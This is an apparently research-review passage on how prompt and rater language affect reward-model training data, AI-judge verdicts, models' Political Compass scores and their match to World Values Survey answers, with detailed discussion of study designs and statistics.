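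The programming subset counts against the explanation that the prompts were easier, because its prompts also came from ShareGPT but its scores were nearly as spread out as the other English ones. Programming may be a special case, though, because code often either works or doesn't. The earlier dataset in the last row is entirely in English and its scores are about as hedged as the multilingual ones, so hedging can occur without another language. Language could still contribute, but no vendor in HelpSteer3-Preference rated both English and other languages, so the effect of language can't be estimated.

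The two workforces also differed in location and instructions. More than half of the raters for general requests were in the United States, while the largest group of multilingual raters, 13%, was in China. The multilingual raters had extra instructions to penalise responses in the wrong language. They also had to justify each choice in English, so all of them could write English, and some may have judged Korean responses with English words in mind.

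These differences affected what the reward models learned. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English subsets and another on the multilingual subset, then tested both on an English benchmark. Given two short responses, one correct and one containing an error, each model scored the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the wrong response was long, the figure fell to 60% for the English model but only to 78% for the multilingual one. This is probably because the responses people preferred in the English subsets were 9% to 19% longer on average than the rejected ones, compared with 4% in the multilingual subset.

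Hedged scores and ShareGPT prompts do not seem to fully explain this resistance to length. On the benchmark's hard comparisons, where the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted, the multilingual reward model was right 80% of the time. The earlier English dataset had equally hedged scores and the same source of prompts, but a model trained on it was right 64.5% of the time. Other possible causes include the vendor, the instructions, the raters' backgrounds and the languages.

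The resulting chatbots also differed in how much they wrote. After training with the English reward model, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote responses averaging 6,920 characters on one set of test questions, up from 1,828. With the multilingual reward model, its average was almost unchanged at 1,830. Some of this gap may come from the length of training, because the best English run lasted 430 steps and the multilingual one only 90. Still, a developer who saw only the results might infer that English speakers want longer answers than everyone else.

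To help separate the effects of language and workforce, Scale AI could rate a few hundred of the Korean pairs and Translated a few hundred of the English ones, under the same instructions. If Scale AI's raters also gave firm judgements in Korean, the workforce would explain the hedging. If both companies' raters hedged in Korean, language would be the better explanation, although the Korean and English raters would still be different people.

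### One rater per language

Smaller studies may have only one rater per language, which makes it impossible to separate differences between languages from differences between raters. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared an AI judge, a language model that decides which of two responses is better, with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese. Each person judged just under 100 pairs of responses. Agreement with the AI judge was similar in all three languages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

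The human and the AI judge both named a clear winner in 74 of 98 Korean pairs but 57 of 98 English ones. The Korean rater may be decisive, Korean may make differences between responses stand out, or the responses may have differed more. The study can't separate these explanations with one rater per language, and more pairs would not help. Similar agreement in the three languages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the effects of a strict rater and of a language in which the AI judges well could offset each other.

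*Aya Model* (2024) had professional raters in seven languages judge most pairs of responses once and some twice, to see how much people differ. Without such repeats, a difference between Serbian and Spanish choices could be ordinary disagreement between two people, even if a study used several raters.

### The same responses in translation

The same reward model or AI judge can compare the same pair of responses in many languages, so differences in its choices can't come from a change of rater. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages, and tested 25 models on them. Every model changed some of its choices when the language changed from English. Language models acting as judges lost about 3% in accuracy on average outside English, while the other types of reward model lost more than 8%.

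A model can have the same average accuracy in two languages and still make different choices in each. If it is right about 80% of pairs in both English and Hindi but wrong about different pairs, its choices could differ between the two languages on up to 40% of pairs. Gureja and colleagues found the most disagreement between languages in general conversation, and less in reasoning and safety, where one response is more clearly right.

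Poor translation explains part of the loss. Google's translations gave accuracies 1 to 3 points higher than those of a weaker translation system. The researchers also asked native speakers to judge a sample of pairs. The native speakers agreed with the original English preference in 84% of Hindi, 87% of Indonesian and 80% of Spanish cases before the team corrected the data, and in 94% to 98% afterwards. The later figures are not independent evidence that translation preserves preferences, because the team had discussed disagreements with the native speakers before recalculating.

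These reward models are now old, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer ones do better on the same benchmark. It also shows that models did worse in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French, after training on examples where the rejected response was in the prompt's language and the preferred response was not. Such data may teach a model that people like answers in a language they did not use.

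Other tests change the language of the response but not of the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, translated responses into ten languages and had reward models score them against the original prompts. The size of the change in scores depended on the model and the language of the prompt, and two of the three best models of one type tended to favour English. Scores can change without affecting a model's choices. For example, a model that deducts two points from every Arabic response will still make the same choice between two Arabic responses. A deduction may even be correct when someone asked in Chinese and got an answer in Arabic.

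The deduction does matter when the two responses are in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested AI judges on such pairs. When the question was not in English, some judges almost always chose the English answer, while others almost always chose the answer in the question's language. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges give more lenient ratings in languages with less training data. This leniency would cancel out in a choice between two Swahili responses, but it would distort a comparison of average scores in Swahili and English.

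Evidence is mixed on how much translation changes AI judges' verdicts. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Fu and Liu, who found low agreement across 25 languages when judges read parallel texts. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), however, tested a judge that checks whether an AI agent did its task correctly. In 153 cases, translation reduced the number of correct verdicts by at most two in any of ten languages. The kind of judgement probably explains much of this contrast, since wording matters less when judging whether an agent booked the right meeting than when judging whether a reply sounds kind.

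Yoon and colleagues translated 2,700 pairs of Chinese, Korean and Thai responses into English and had the same AI judge assess them again. One model's share of wins barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.1%, but the judge's individual verdicts before and after translation had a correlation of only 0.78. Some of the disagreement may be due to randomness in the judge, which the study could have measured by having it assess the untranslated responses twice. The effect on ranking the two models is negligible, but the changed verdicts could matter more when training a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons.

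A majority vote across languages is not a reliable remedy, since *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that such votes were sometimes less accurate than a single judgement. The paper's own training method improved both accuracy and consistency. Consistency is a sensible goal for questions with one right answer, but for a request such as "help me talk to my mom", a judge that always chose the same reply in Hindi and English might miss a real difference in what people want.

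### Asking the same person in two languages

No published study appears to have had the same bilingual people judge the same AI responses in two languages. The closest study, *Lost in Translation* (2025), asked bilingual readers how much explanatory text they wanted on a chart, and they preferred more in English than in their native language. If the same were true of chatbot responses, language would affect preferences in the same direction as the length difference in HelpSteer3-Preference. But reading a chart is a different task, and many of the readers may have been used to technical English.

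Researchers could test directly whether language changes ratings by asking 300 Korean–English bilinguals to judge 40 pairs of responses, then judge them again a few weeks later. A random half would see the pairs in the other language the second time, and the rest would see them in the same language. The raters, employer, instructions and content would stay the same throughout. Suppose the raters who kept the same language reversed 20% of their choices, and those who switched reversed 27%. The 20% would be ordinary inconsistency, and the additional 7 points would come from language and translation together. A second translation could help separate those two effects.

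The direction of the reversals would matter as much as their number. If most favored the shorter response in Korean, a reward model would learn to score shorter responses higher in Korean, but if they were evenly split, the average reward would hardly change. The raters could also state how strong each preference was. If the same people said "slightly better" more often in Korean, language or translation would be at least part of the reason for hedging, whatever the vendors did.

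Such a study would not reveal what people who speak only Korean prefer. Developers would also still have to decide which of a bilingual rater's two choices to train on. For a chatbot answering in Korean, the choice made in Korean is the natural one, unless a bad translation caused it. Bilingual raters should not be hard to find, since NVIDIA's multilingual raters have already read responses in one language and explained their choices in another.

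## Political questionnaires given to models in several languages

Most studies that test for language effects in models' own political answers use the Political Compass. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did the most to separate the effect of language from the effects of translation and chance. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and Qwen-2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Across three languages and four runs, the models gave usable answers to 99.8% of the questions.

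### From answers to a score

Of the 62 statements, 18 count towards an economic score, 43 towards a social score, and one towards neither. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points. For example, the first statement is that globalisation should serve humanity before corporations. On the economic axis, "strongly agree" is worth −2 points, "agree" 0, "disagree" 5 and "strongly disagree" 7. The researchers average each statement's points over the four runs, add them up and rescale the sums:

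economic score = sum / 8 + 0.38

social score = sum / 19.5 + 2.41

Both scores run from −10 to 10. Lower scores are more left-wing on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

To compare two languages, the researchers match the statements. For each statement, they subtract the model's average points in one language from its average points in the other:

shift = (1 / c) × sum over statements of (points in French − points in English)

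Here c is 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social axis. If a model strongly agrees with the globalisation statement in all four English runs (an average score of −2), but in French strongly agrees twice and agrees twice (an average of −1), that statement adds 1/8, or 0.125, to the French–English shift. A statement counts only if it has a usable answer in both languages, so a missing answer can't create a shift by itself.

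Levy Yeyati and colleagues judge the size of a shift in two ways. The first is item resampling, in which they draw 18 statements at random from the 18 economic ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the shift. They do this 10,000 times. If nearly all the results fall on the same side of zero, the shift does not depend on a few statements. They also compare the shift with its standard deviation across the four runs.

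A difference between languages can be large relative to the variation between runs and still depend on which statements the questionnaire includes. Mistral Large scored 1.31 points further left in French than in English, about four times the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.32. But the 95% interval from item resampling ran from −3.19 to 0.94, so a different selection of statements could have reversed the result.

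### Scores in three languages

| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

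Every model scores left of centre in every language. All are also on the libertarian side, except GPT-3.5 in French. GPT-3.5 shifts the most, with an economic score 4.78 points higher in French than in English, about the change expected if it switched between "disagree" and "agree" on seven of the 18 economic statements. Qwen-2.5 hardly shifts, and none of its shifts passes the resampling test. The direction also varies by model, with French moving GPT-3.5 to the right and GPT-5.2 to the left.

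Response style could account for some of GPT-3.5's movement. Under the published scoring weights, a respondent who answers "agree" to everything scores 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social axis, while one who answers "disagree" to everything scores −0.24 and −2.41. The social scores are so far apart because agreement counts as authoritarian for 31 of the 43 social statements. GPT-3.5's French position lies most of the way from its English position to the position for agreeing with everything, so agreeing more often in French could produce much of the shift on both axes. This is only a possibility, since Braun found no general tendency for models to agree, but counting the "agree" answers in each language would be a simple check.

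### Reversed rankings

Five models form ten pairs. On the economic axis, four pairs change order between English and Spanish, and four between English and French. On the social axis, the counts are four and five. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English ranking of these models barely predicts their ranking in Spanish or French.

The economic reversals in Spanish are more convincing than the social ones. All four economic reversals occur because Mistral Large moves from the rightmost position in English to the leftmost in Spanish. Its English score is at least 0.78 points from every other model's, and three of the four reversals also occur with a second Spanish translation. The four social reversals are all among GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, whose Spanish scores are within 0.31 points of one another, so another set of runs could easily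 put them in a different order. In English, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 points apart on the social axis.

Between English and Spanish, a model's economic score shifts by an average of 0.80 points, ignoring direction. That is more than the average distance between two models in English (0.58) but only about a tenth of the range of scores that Levy Yeyati and colleagues observed. It is therefore much safer to claim that these models lean left in all three languages than to claim that one leans further left than another.

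### A second translation

Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the official Spanish versions of all 62 statements and flagged ten whose meaning had changed. These contributed 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Leaving them out did not reverse any Spanish–English shift that had passed the resampling test.

They then used the translation program DeepL to translate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French, instead of using the official versions. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. The shifts were still similar, with correlations between the official and machine versions of 0.94 or more for every pair of languages on both axes. Of the 13 shifts that had passed the resampling test, 12 kept their direction and passed again. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish,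 which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19.

The correlations look stronger than they are, because each is based on only five models and GPT-3.5 is far from the others. Without GPT-3.5, the economic correlation would be about 0.79 for Spanish–English and 0.85 for French–English. Both versions of these shifts also use the same English answers, so chance error in those answers makes the two versions more alike. The Spanish–French comparison avoids this second problem, and its correlations were still 0.95 and 0.98.

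A faulty official translation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shifts. This favours a language effect over a translation effect, but the second translation was compared with the same English wording, which may be unusual too.

### Rewording the English as well

To vary the wording on both sides, Levy Yeyati and colleagues had DeepL translate all three official questionnaires into German and back. This changed 53 of the English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. The table compares the economic shifts from all three exercises.

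| Model | Spanish − English: official | Machine translation | All reworded | French − English: official | Machine translation | All reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 | 0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
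| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 |

GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappears, and the other four models now score further left in Spanish than in English. Shifts in the English answers probably account for much of this change. Rewording the English questionnaire moved four models' economic scores 0.91 to 2.47 points to the right, more than the average difference between English and Spanish. These answers came from a separate session, and translating the statements into German and back may have altered the meaning of some. Even so, rewording the English text can evidently affect a score as much as changing the language.

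The French results are more robust. GPT-3.5 still moves well to the right on the economic axis, and it shifts by 3.82 points on the social axis, compared with 4.18 under the official wording.

### Another test and other identities

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also gave the models the Political Coordinates Test from IDRlabs. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left economically in Spanish than in English, while GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right. Only Mistral Large shifted clearly to the left on economics in Spanish on both tests. The IDRlabs test has no official scoring weights, so the researchers devised their own, which makes the results less reliable than those from the Political Compass.

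In an earlier working paper by the same team, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), Qwen-2.5 moved 0.59 points to the right in Spanish and Mistral Large hardly moved, averaged over six conditions. In one condition the model received no political identity, and in each of the other five it answered as a supporter of a different Argentine political movement. This averaging may explain why the figures seem to contradict the later study.

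When the models were given no political identity, the economic shifts were −0.17 for Qwen-2.5 and −1.75 for Mistral Large, close to the later study's 0.00 and −1.72. In Spanish, Mistral Large's answers moved left when it played a *peronista* (−0.71) but right when it played a *libertario* (1.13), and averaging cancelled the differences. The shift without an identity was therefore repeatable, but it didn't carry over when a model played a political role.

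### More languages

Studies with more languages find larger differences, but translation and comprehension problems are also harder to rule out. *Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages, using machine translations of the questionnaire. It measured how far each model's positions in individual languages were, on average, from its mean position across languages. The distance was 3.15 points, compared with 1.24 when the models were questioned in English but told to answer as a citizen of various countries.

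Some of this movement may come from models that did not understand the questions. No model completed the test in more than 28 of the 33 languages, and Mistral's smallest model completed it in only 14. Random answers would put a model near the centre of the compass, and the average position across languages was closer to the centre than the average across nationalities. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, which Helwe and colleagues say could be due to a bad translation. Under the weights above, those answers score 0.0 economically and −4.4 socially, so a faulty translation would look like a clear libertarian position.

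Helwe and colleagues also found that smaller models' positions tended to vary less across languages. The position of Meta's Llama 3 varied by 2.66 points in the 3-billion-parameter version and 3.80 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models follow the prompt better. But the small Llama was already near the centre on average, so its position had less room to shift towards the centre if it handled a language poorly.

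Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used official versions of the Political Compass in 14 languages, which reduces the translation problem. They tested seven open-weight models, using 11 wordings of the instruction that introduced each statement. Of the 91 possible language pairs, the number with significantly different social scores ranged from 16 for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 53 for the larger Aya Expanse model. Larger models generally had more such pairs, although the count fell from 49 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to 43 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

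The number of significant language pairs can rise even when the differences between languages shrink. The smaller Aya model's positions were spread over several quadrants of the compass, while the larger model's were nearly all in a tight cluster, yet the number of significant pairs on the social axis rose from 28 in the smaller model to 53 in the larger. The test compares the gap between two languages with the variation across the 11 instructions, so even a small gap can be significant if a model's answers are consistent. The statements stayed the same across instructions, so consistent answers don't rule out a mistranslated statement.

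Larger models tended to move left, with Persian, Polish, Slovenian and Turkish as the main exceptions. Persian also stood out for ChatGPT in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (2025), which compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in 14 languages. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, Persian was also among the languages with the most unusable answers, especially from the larger Aya model. If a missing answer adds nothing to the sum, it has the same effect as "agree", which is worth zero points for every statement, so refusals alone could move a model's score.

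### A study that found almost no difference

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found very few differences between models' answers in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. The models could only agree or disagree. The researchers worded each statement and its instructions in many ways and asked for 30 answers to each version.

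Before comparing languages, the researchers checked whether each model was consistent, for example by giving the same answer to a paraphrase and the opposite answer to a negated statement. Six of the 15 models passed more than half of the checks on average, and only these were compared across languages. Language had no significant effect on their overall left–right position. On individual issues, the models supported environmental protection more in German, Italian and Spanish than in English.

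The researchers then trained two of the models on statements from English-language party manifestos to make one version of each more left-wing and another more right-wing. The answers moved in the intended direction in all five languages, with few differences between languages. This suggests that whatever produces a model's political answers is largely shared across these languages.

### Why the studies disagree

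| Study | Models compared | Languages | Questionnaire | How it judges a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 5 | 3 | Political Compass, official and machine versions | Matched statements, resampling and repeated runs |
| Helwe and colleagues | 15 | 33 | Political Compass, machine translations | Distance from the model's average position |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 7 | 14 | Political Compass, official versions | Total scores under 11 instructions |
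| Weeber and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 239 voting-advice statements | Opinions on statements, averaged over many wordings |

The choice of languages can't be the whole explanation, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues found large shifts between English, French and Spanish, all of which Weeber and colleagues tested. Closely related languages can also give different results. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports an average political stance for each language on a scale where zero is neutral. The 95% interval for Portuguese (−3.35 to −1.59) does not overlap with the one for Spanish (−0.97 to 0.86).

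Model size and the consistency checks don't explain the disagreement either. Most of Weeber and colleagues' models were small, and Helwe and colleagues found small models steadier. But Weeber and colleagues also included GPT-3.5, whose answers shifted most in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study. OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 between the two studies, but the model passed the consistency checks, so they can't have removed its shift. The Qwen-2.5 model that hardly shifted is also large, with 72 billion parameters.

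Averaging over wordings probably matters more than the filter. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the questionnaire, GPT-3.5's economic shift in Spanish disappeared, so an average over many wordings might well have shown little difference. This argument is less convincing for French, where GPT-3.5's shifts remained after both the second translation and the rewording.

"Significant" also means different things in these studies. Gurgurov and colleagues compare total scores based on the same 62 statements, so a small but consistent gap can be significant. In their tests of individual models, Weeber and colleagues compare all the opinions in one language with all those in another without matching the statements. A model may strongly favour one environmental policy and oppose the next, and this variation can hide a small shift in most of its opinions.

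An overall result for several models can also hide shifts in opposite directions. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, the five economic shifts between English and Spanish average only 0.05 points because the shifts for GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large nearly cancel out. Weeber and colleagues do report significant language effects for a few individual models.

The choice of questionnaire may explain much of the remaining difference. A voting-advice statement usually proposes a specific policy, while the Political Compass also asks about astrology, abstract art and sex outside marriage. A model's answers about a tax may depend less on language than its answers about discipline or morality. Answer formats also differ, but a two-option format misses only changes in strength, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", and GPT-3.5's shift in French is too large to consist of such changes alone. None of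 these studies gave GPT-3.5 both questionnaires in English and French with the same instructions and number of wordings, which would show how much the questionnaire matters.

### Whether a model has a position to measure

Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the shifts as a property of the measurement, so a score describes only a model's answers in one language to one version of one test. They did not formally test for measurement invariance.

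Some evidence suggests that a model's answers reflect a disposition that extends beyond one questionnaire. A model's answers to the official and machine-translated statements nearly always had a correlation between 0.93 and 0.97, so they are far from arbitrary. After Weeber and colleagues trained their models on English manifestos, the short opinion pieces the models wrote about policies also tended to move in the intended direction, which suggests that the disposition affects free writing as well as multiple-choice answers.

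But the same research gives little reason to think that models have a precise position that language merely obscures. Repeating the questions gives stable answers, while changing the English wording or the assigned identity can move them by a point or more. If there were a precise position, better translations and more runs should bring the measurements closer to it. Helwe and colleagues cite work by Röttger and colleagues showing that models often decline to give an opinion, or argue for several, when they aren't forced to choose. Forcing a choice may therefore create some of the apparent precision.

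The most defensible reading is that these models had a broad political leaning but no exact position. They can be described as left of centre in English, Spanish and French, but a claim such as "0.8 points to the left of its competitor" is accurate only if it also names the language and the questionnaire. The shifts between languages still matter to users. Someone who uses a chatbot only in French receives its French answers, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that she can't see how it treats people who write in English. They recommend that evaluators publish a separate score for each language, since most political testing of models has been in English.

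None of the models in these studies is current. GPT-5.2 was the newest in the main study, and OpenAI has since released more capable models. Results from older models predict those of newer ones poorly. The economic shift between English and French was 4.78 points to the right in GPT-3.5, 0.94 to the left in GPT-4o, and 1.72 to the left in GPT-5.2.

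## Whether models answer like the speakers of the prompt language

A model might answer more like Arabic speakers when asked in Arabic, because it learns the language largely from texts they wrote, which carry their views on religion, family and government. Labat and colleagues (2026) contrast two possibilities: a model may act like a polyglot that gives the same answer in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual models that each express different values. Most of the evidence best fits a third possibility, in which the answers change with the language without getting closer to those of its speakers.

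### Measuring the distance

To test the idea, researchers compare a model's answers with those that people gave to the WVS. For questions with ordered options, Wedgwood and colleagues count the steps along the answer scale between the model's answer and each person's. If the model picks option *a* out of K options, then

distance = sum over options k of (share of people choosing k) × |k − a| / (K − 1)

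In this invented example, 40% of people interviewed in Arabic strongly agree with a statement, 35% agree, 15% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. When prompted in English, the model answers "disagree". That is two steps from the answer of 40% of the people and one step from that of 45%, so the distance is (0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 1) / 3 = 0.42. When prompted in Arabic, the model answers "agree", which is one step from the answer of 55% of the people and two steps from that of 10%, so the distance falls to 0.25. Wedgwood and colleagues call this improvement of 0.17 directional alignment. It is negative if changing the prompt language moves the model's answer further from the people's answers.

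Because people split 40/35/15/10 in this example, no single answer could have a distance below 0.25. A model that answered many times and reproduced that split would have a distance of 0. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded 21,008 answers, which works out at one for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. Their distances of around 0.3 therefore partly reflect disagreement among people, and the changes in distance are more informative than the distances themselves.

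### Early tests

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first tests in 2023, using questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center. According to the review in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026), the model's English answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and several European and South American countries. Naming a country in the English prompt could bring the answers closer to those of people there, but risked stereotyping. Asking in Russian, Turkish, or Chinese without naming a country did not consistently bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

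Other early results were mixed. Cao and colleagues found that ChatGPT generally matched a culture better when prompted in that culture's language. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models detailed personas in Arabic and English and found that using a culture's own language did not consistently improve the match. All the models they tested matched Americans better than Egyptians.

### Four newer models and thirteen countries

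Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models with four kinds of prompt. One was just the question in the local language. The other three also named the country, by stating that the user came from it, telling the model to answer as if it came from there, or asking it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows each prompt's improvement over the model's answer to the plain English question.

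| Model | Language only | User's country | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language altered the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average. If every question had four options, that would be a one-step change on about a third of the questions. But the changes moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the language's speakers. With only one answer per question, some of this movement may be due to chance.

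Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts did about equally well. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The gains were largest on religion, and most models also improved on topics such as gender roles and work. Trust in institutions and questions about democracy remained difficult.

The country prompts were in the local language, so a prompt about Egypt was in Arabic. The comparison therefore shows that naming the country has an effect beyond that of the language, but not whether the local language was needed at all. Kenya is a partial test of this. Its questions were in English, like the baseline, so any improvement came from naming the country, and Kenya was among the countries where predictions consistently improved most. For Great Britain and the United States, GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 and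 0.025, probably because less adjustment was needed.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for particular languages. When asked to predict Arab respondents' answers, the Arabic model Jais moved away from them (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved closer (0.114). The Hindi model Airavata improved by 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. This suggests that text in a language may not be enough to convey its speakers' values, but these models also have far fewer parameters than the leading ones, so their size may have held them back.

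### Naming the country in English

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté included the missing condition, a prompt in English that names another culture. They asked ten models 39 questions from the WVS and 24 from a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, in 11 languages matched to 11 countries or regions. Native speakers checked and edited the translations, and each model answered every version of a question 12 times. All ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

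Agreement here is the correlation, for each question, between a model's answers and people's answers across countries. It is positive when the model tends to give higher answers for the countries where people gave higher answers. The table shows the average over all ten models.

| Prompt | WVS questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "from the perspective of a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
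| Local language, naming the culture | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, naming the culture | 0.44 | 0.53 |

On this measure, naming the culture matters more than using its language, and the local language even weakens the result. This may be because models learned about many cultures from English texts, an explanation Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite from earlier work. If so, the models would be describing Egyptians as English-language writers see them.

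A second analysis compared the pattern of answers across 23 WVS questions, one country at a time. The next table gives the correlations for prompts that asked for a human perspective but named no culture.

| People in | English prompt | Own-language prompt | Best other language | Own-language prompt, compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.25 (Hindi) | 0.69 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 (Arabic) | 0.67 |
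| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.33 (Arabic) | 0.67 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.37 (Hindi) | 0.67 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.42 (Hindi) | 0.81 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.41 (Arabic, Chinese) | 0.75 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.41 (Hindi) | 0.76 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 (Chinese) | 0.78 |

The second and third columns give the hypothesis some support. Asking in Hindi instead of English raised the correlation with Indians from −0.03 to 0.25, and Arabic, Turkish, Persian and Chinese prompts had similar effects. But the fourth column suggests that the particular language matters little. Turks' answers were closer to the models' answers in Arabic than to those in Turkish, and Russians' answers were much closer to the models' answers in Hindi than to those in Russian. Several languages seem to shift the models' answers in a broadly similar direction, away from their English answers and towards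 those of people in many non-Western countries. The last column shows that these shifts are small, since in all eight languages the models' answers resembled those of Germans more than those of the language's own speakers.

The second analysis also weakens the conclusion that the local language adds nothing once the prompt names the culture. The correlation was higher with a local-language prompt than with an English one for China (0.53 against 0.43) and India (0.33 against 0.20), but lower for Egypt (0.41 against 0.48). The best prompt therefore depends on the country and on which kind of agreement the researcher wants.

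Some of the apparent agreement may come from how the questionnaire was translated. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the official German version of the WVS turns "having casual sex" into sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. People and models both read this narrower wording, so both may condemn the behavior more in German, which would look like shared values. The translation can't fully explain why models track national differences on this question, because they also tracked them with the English wording when the prompt named the culture.

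### Moral judgements and dilemmas

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used more languages but only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable actions such as tax evasion, abortion and political violence are. They asked ten times in each of the languages that the WVS and its European counterpart had used in each country. For countries with several interview languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews.

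The model's answers varied between languages, but they were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. This is partly due to the study's design, because the model's single set of English answers represents both Britons and the Kenyans interviewed in English, which removes the difference between them.

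The effect depended on the subject. The model condemned fare dodging, tax evasion and bribery almost completely in every language, which left little room for national differences. Its answers on abortion, divorce and homosexuality stayed close to the range found in Western countries, while its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers did. Vicario and colleagues write that the model was more restrictive than people in non-Western countries on abortion and similar issues. This is hard to reconcile with answers close to Western values, which are usually more permissive, and elsewhere they interpret the same sign as "more acceptable". The direction of the difference is therefore less certain than the narrow range of answers.

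*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas instead of survey questions. Its dataset, C-Voices, contains 14,400 dilemmas in each of six languages. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds one of 12 official Chinese social values, such as harmony, patriotism or the rule of law, and one that conflicts with it. The researchers drew the topics from the *People's Daily* newspaper, had a DeepSeek model write the dilemmas in Chinese, and had students check the translations. Four open-weight models then rated how much they favoured the action that upholds the value. The table gives average ratings out of 100 in four of the languages.

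| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the four models supported Chinese values most strongly when prompted in Chinese. This is evidence against the idea that the prompt language brings out its speakers' values. Mistral, which was trained mainly on English, may have scored low in Chinese only because it handled the text poorly. The test is also weak, because few people anywhere would choose personal gain over integrity or justice, and Xu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the dilemmas for comparison.

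The response format also affected the results. Qwen3-8B's ratings differed by almost five points between Chinese and English, but when it had to choose between the two actions, it chose the one that upheld the Chinese value 61.7% to 62.7% of the time in all four languages.

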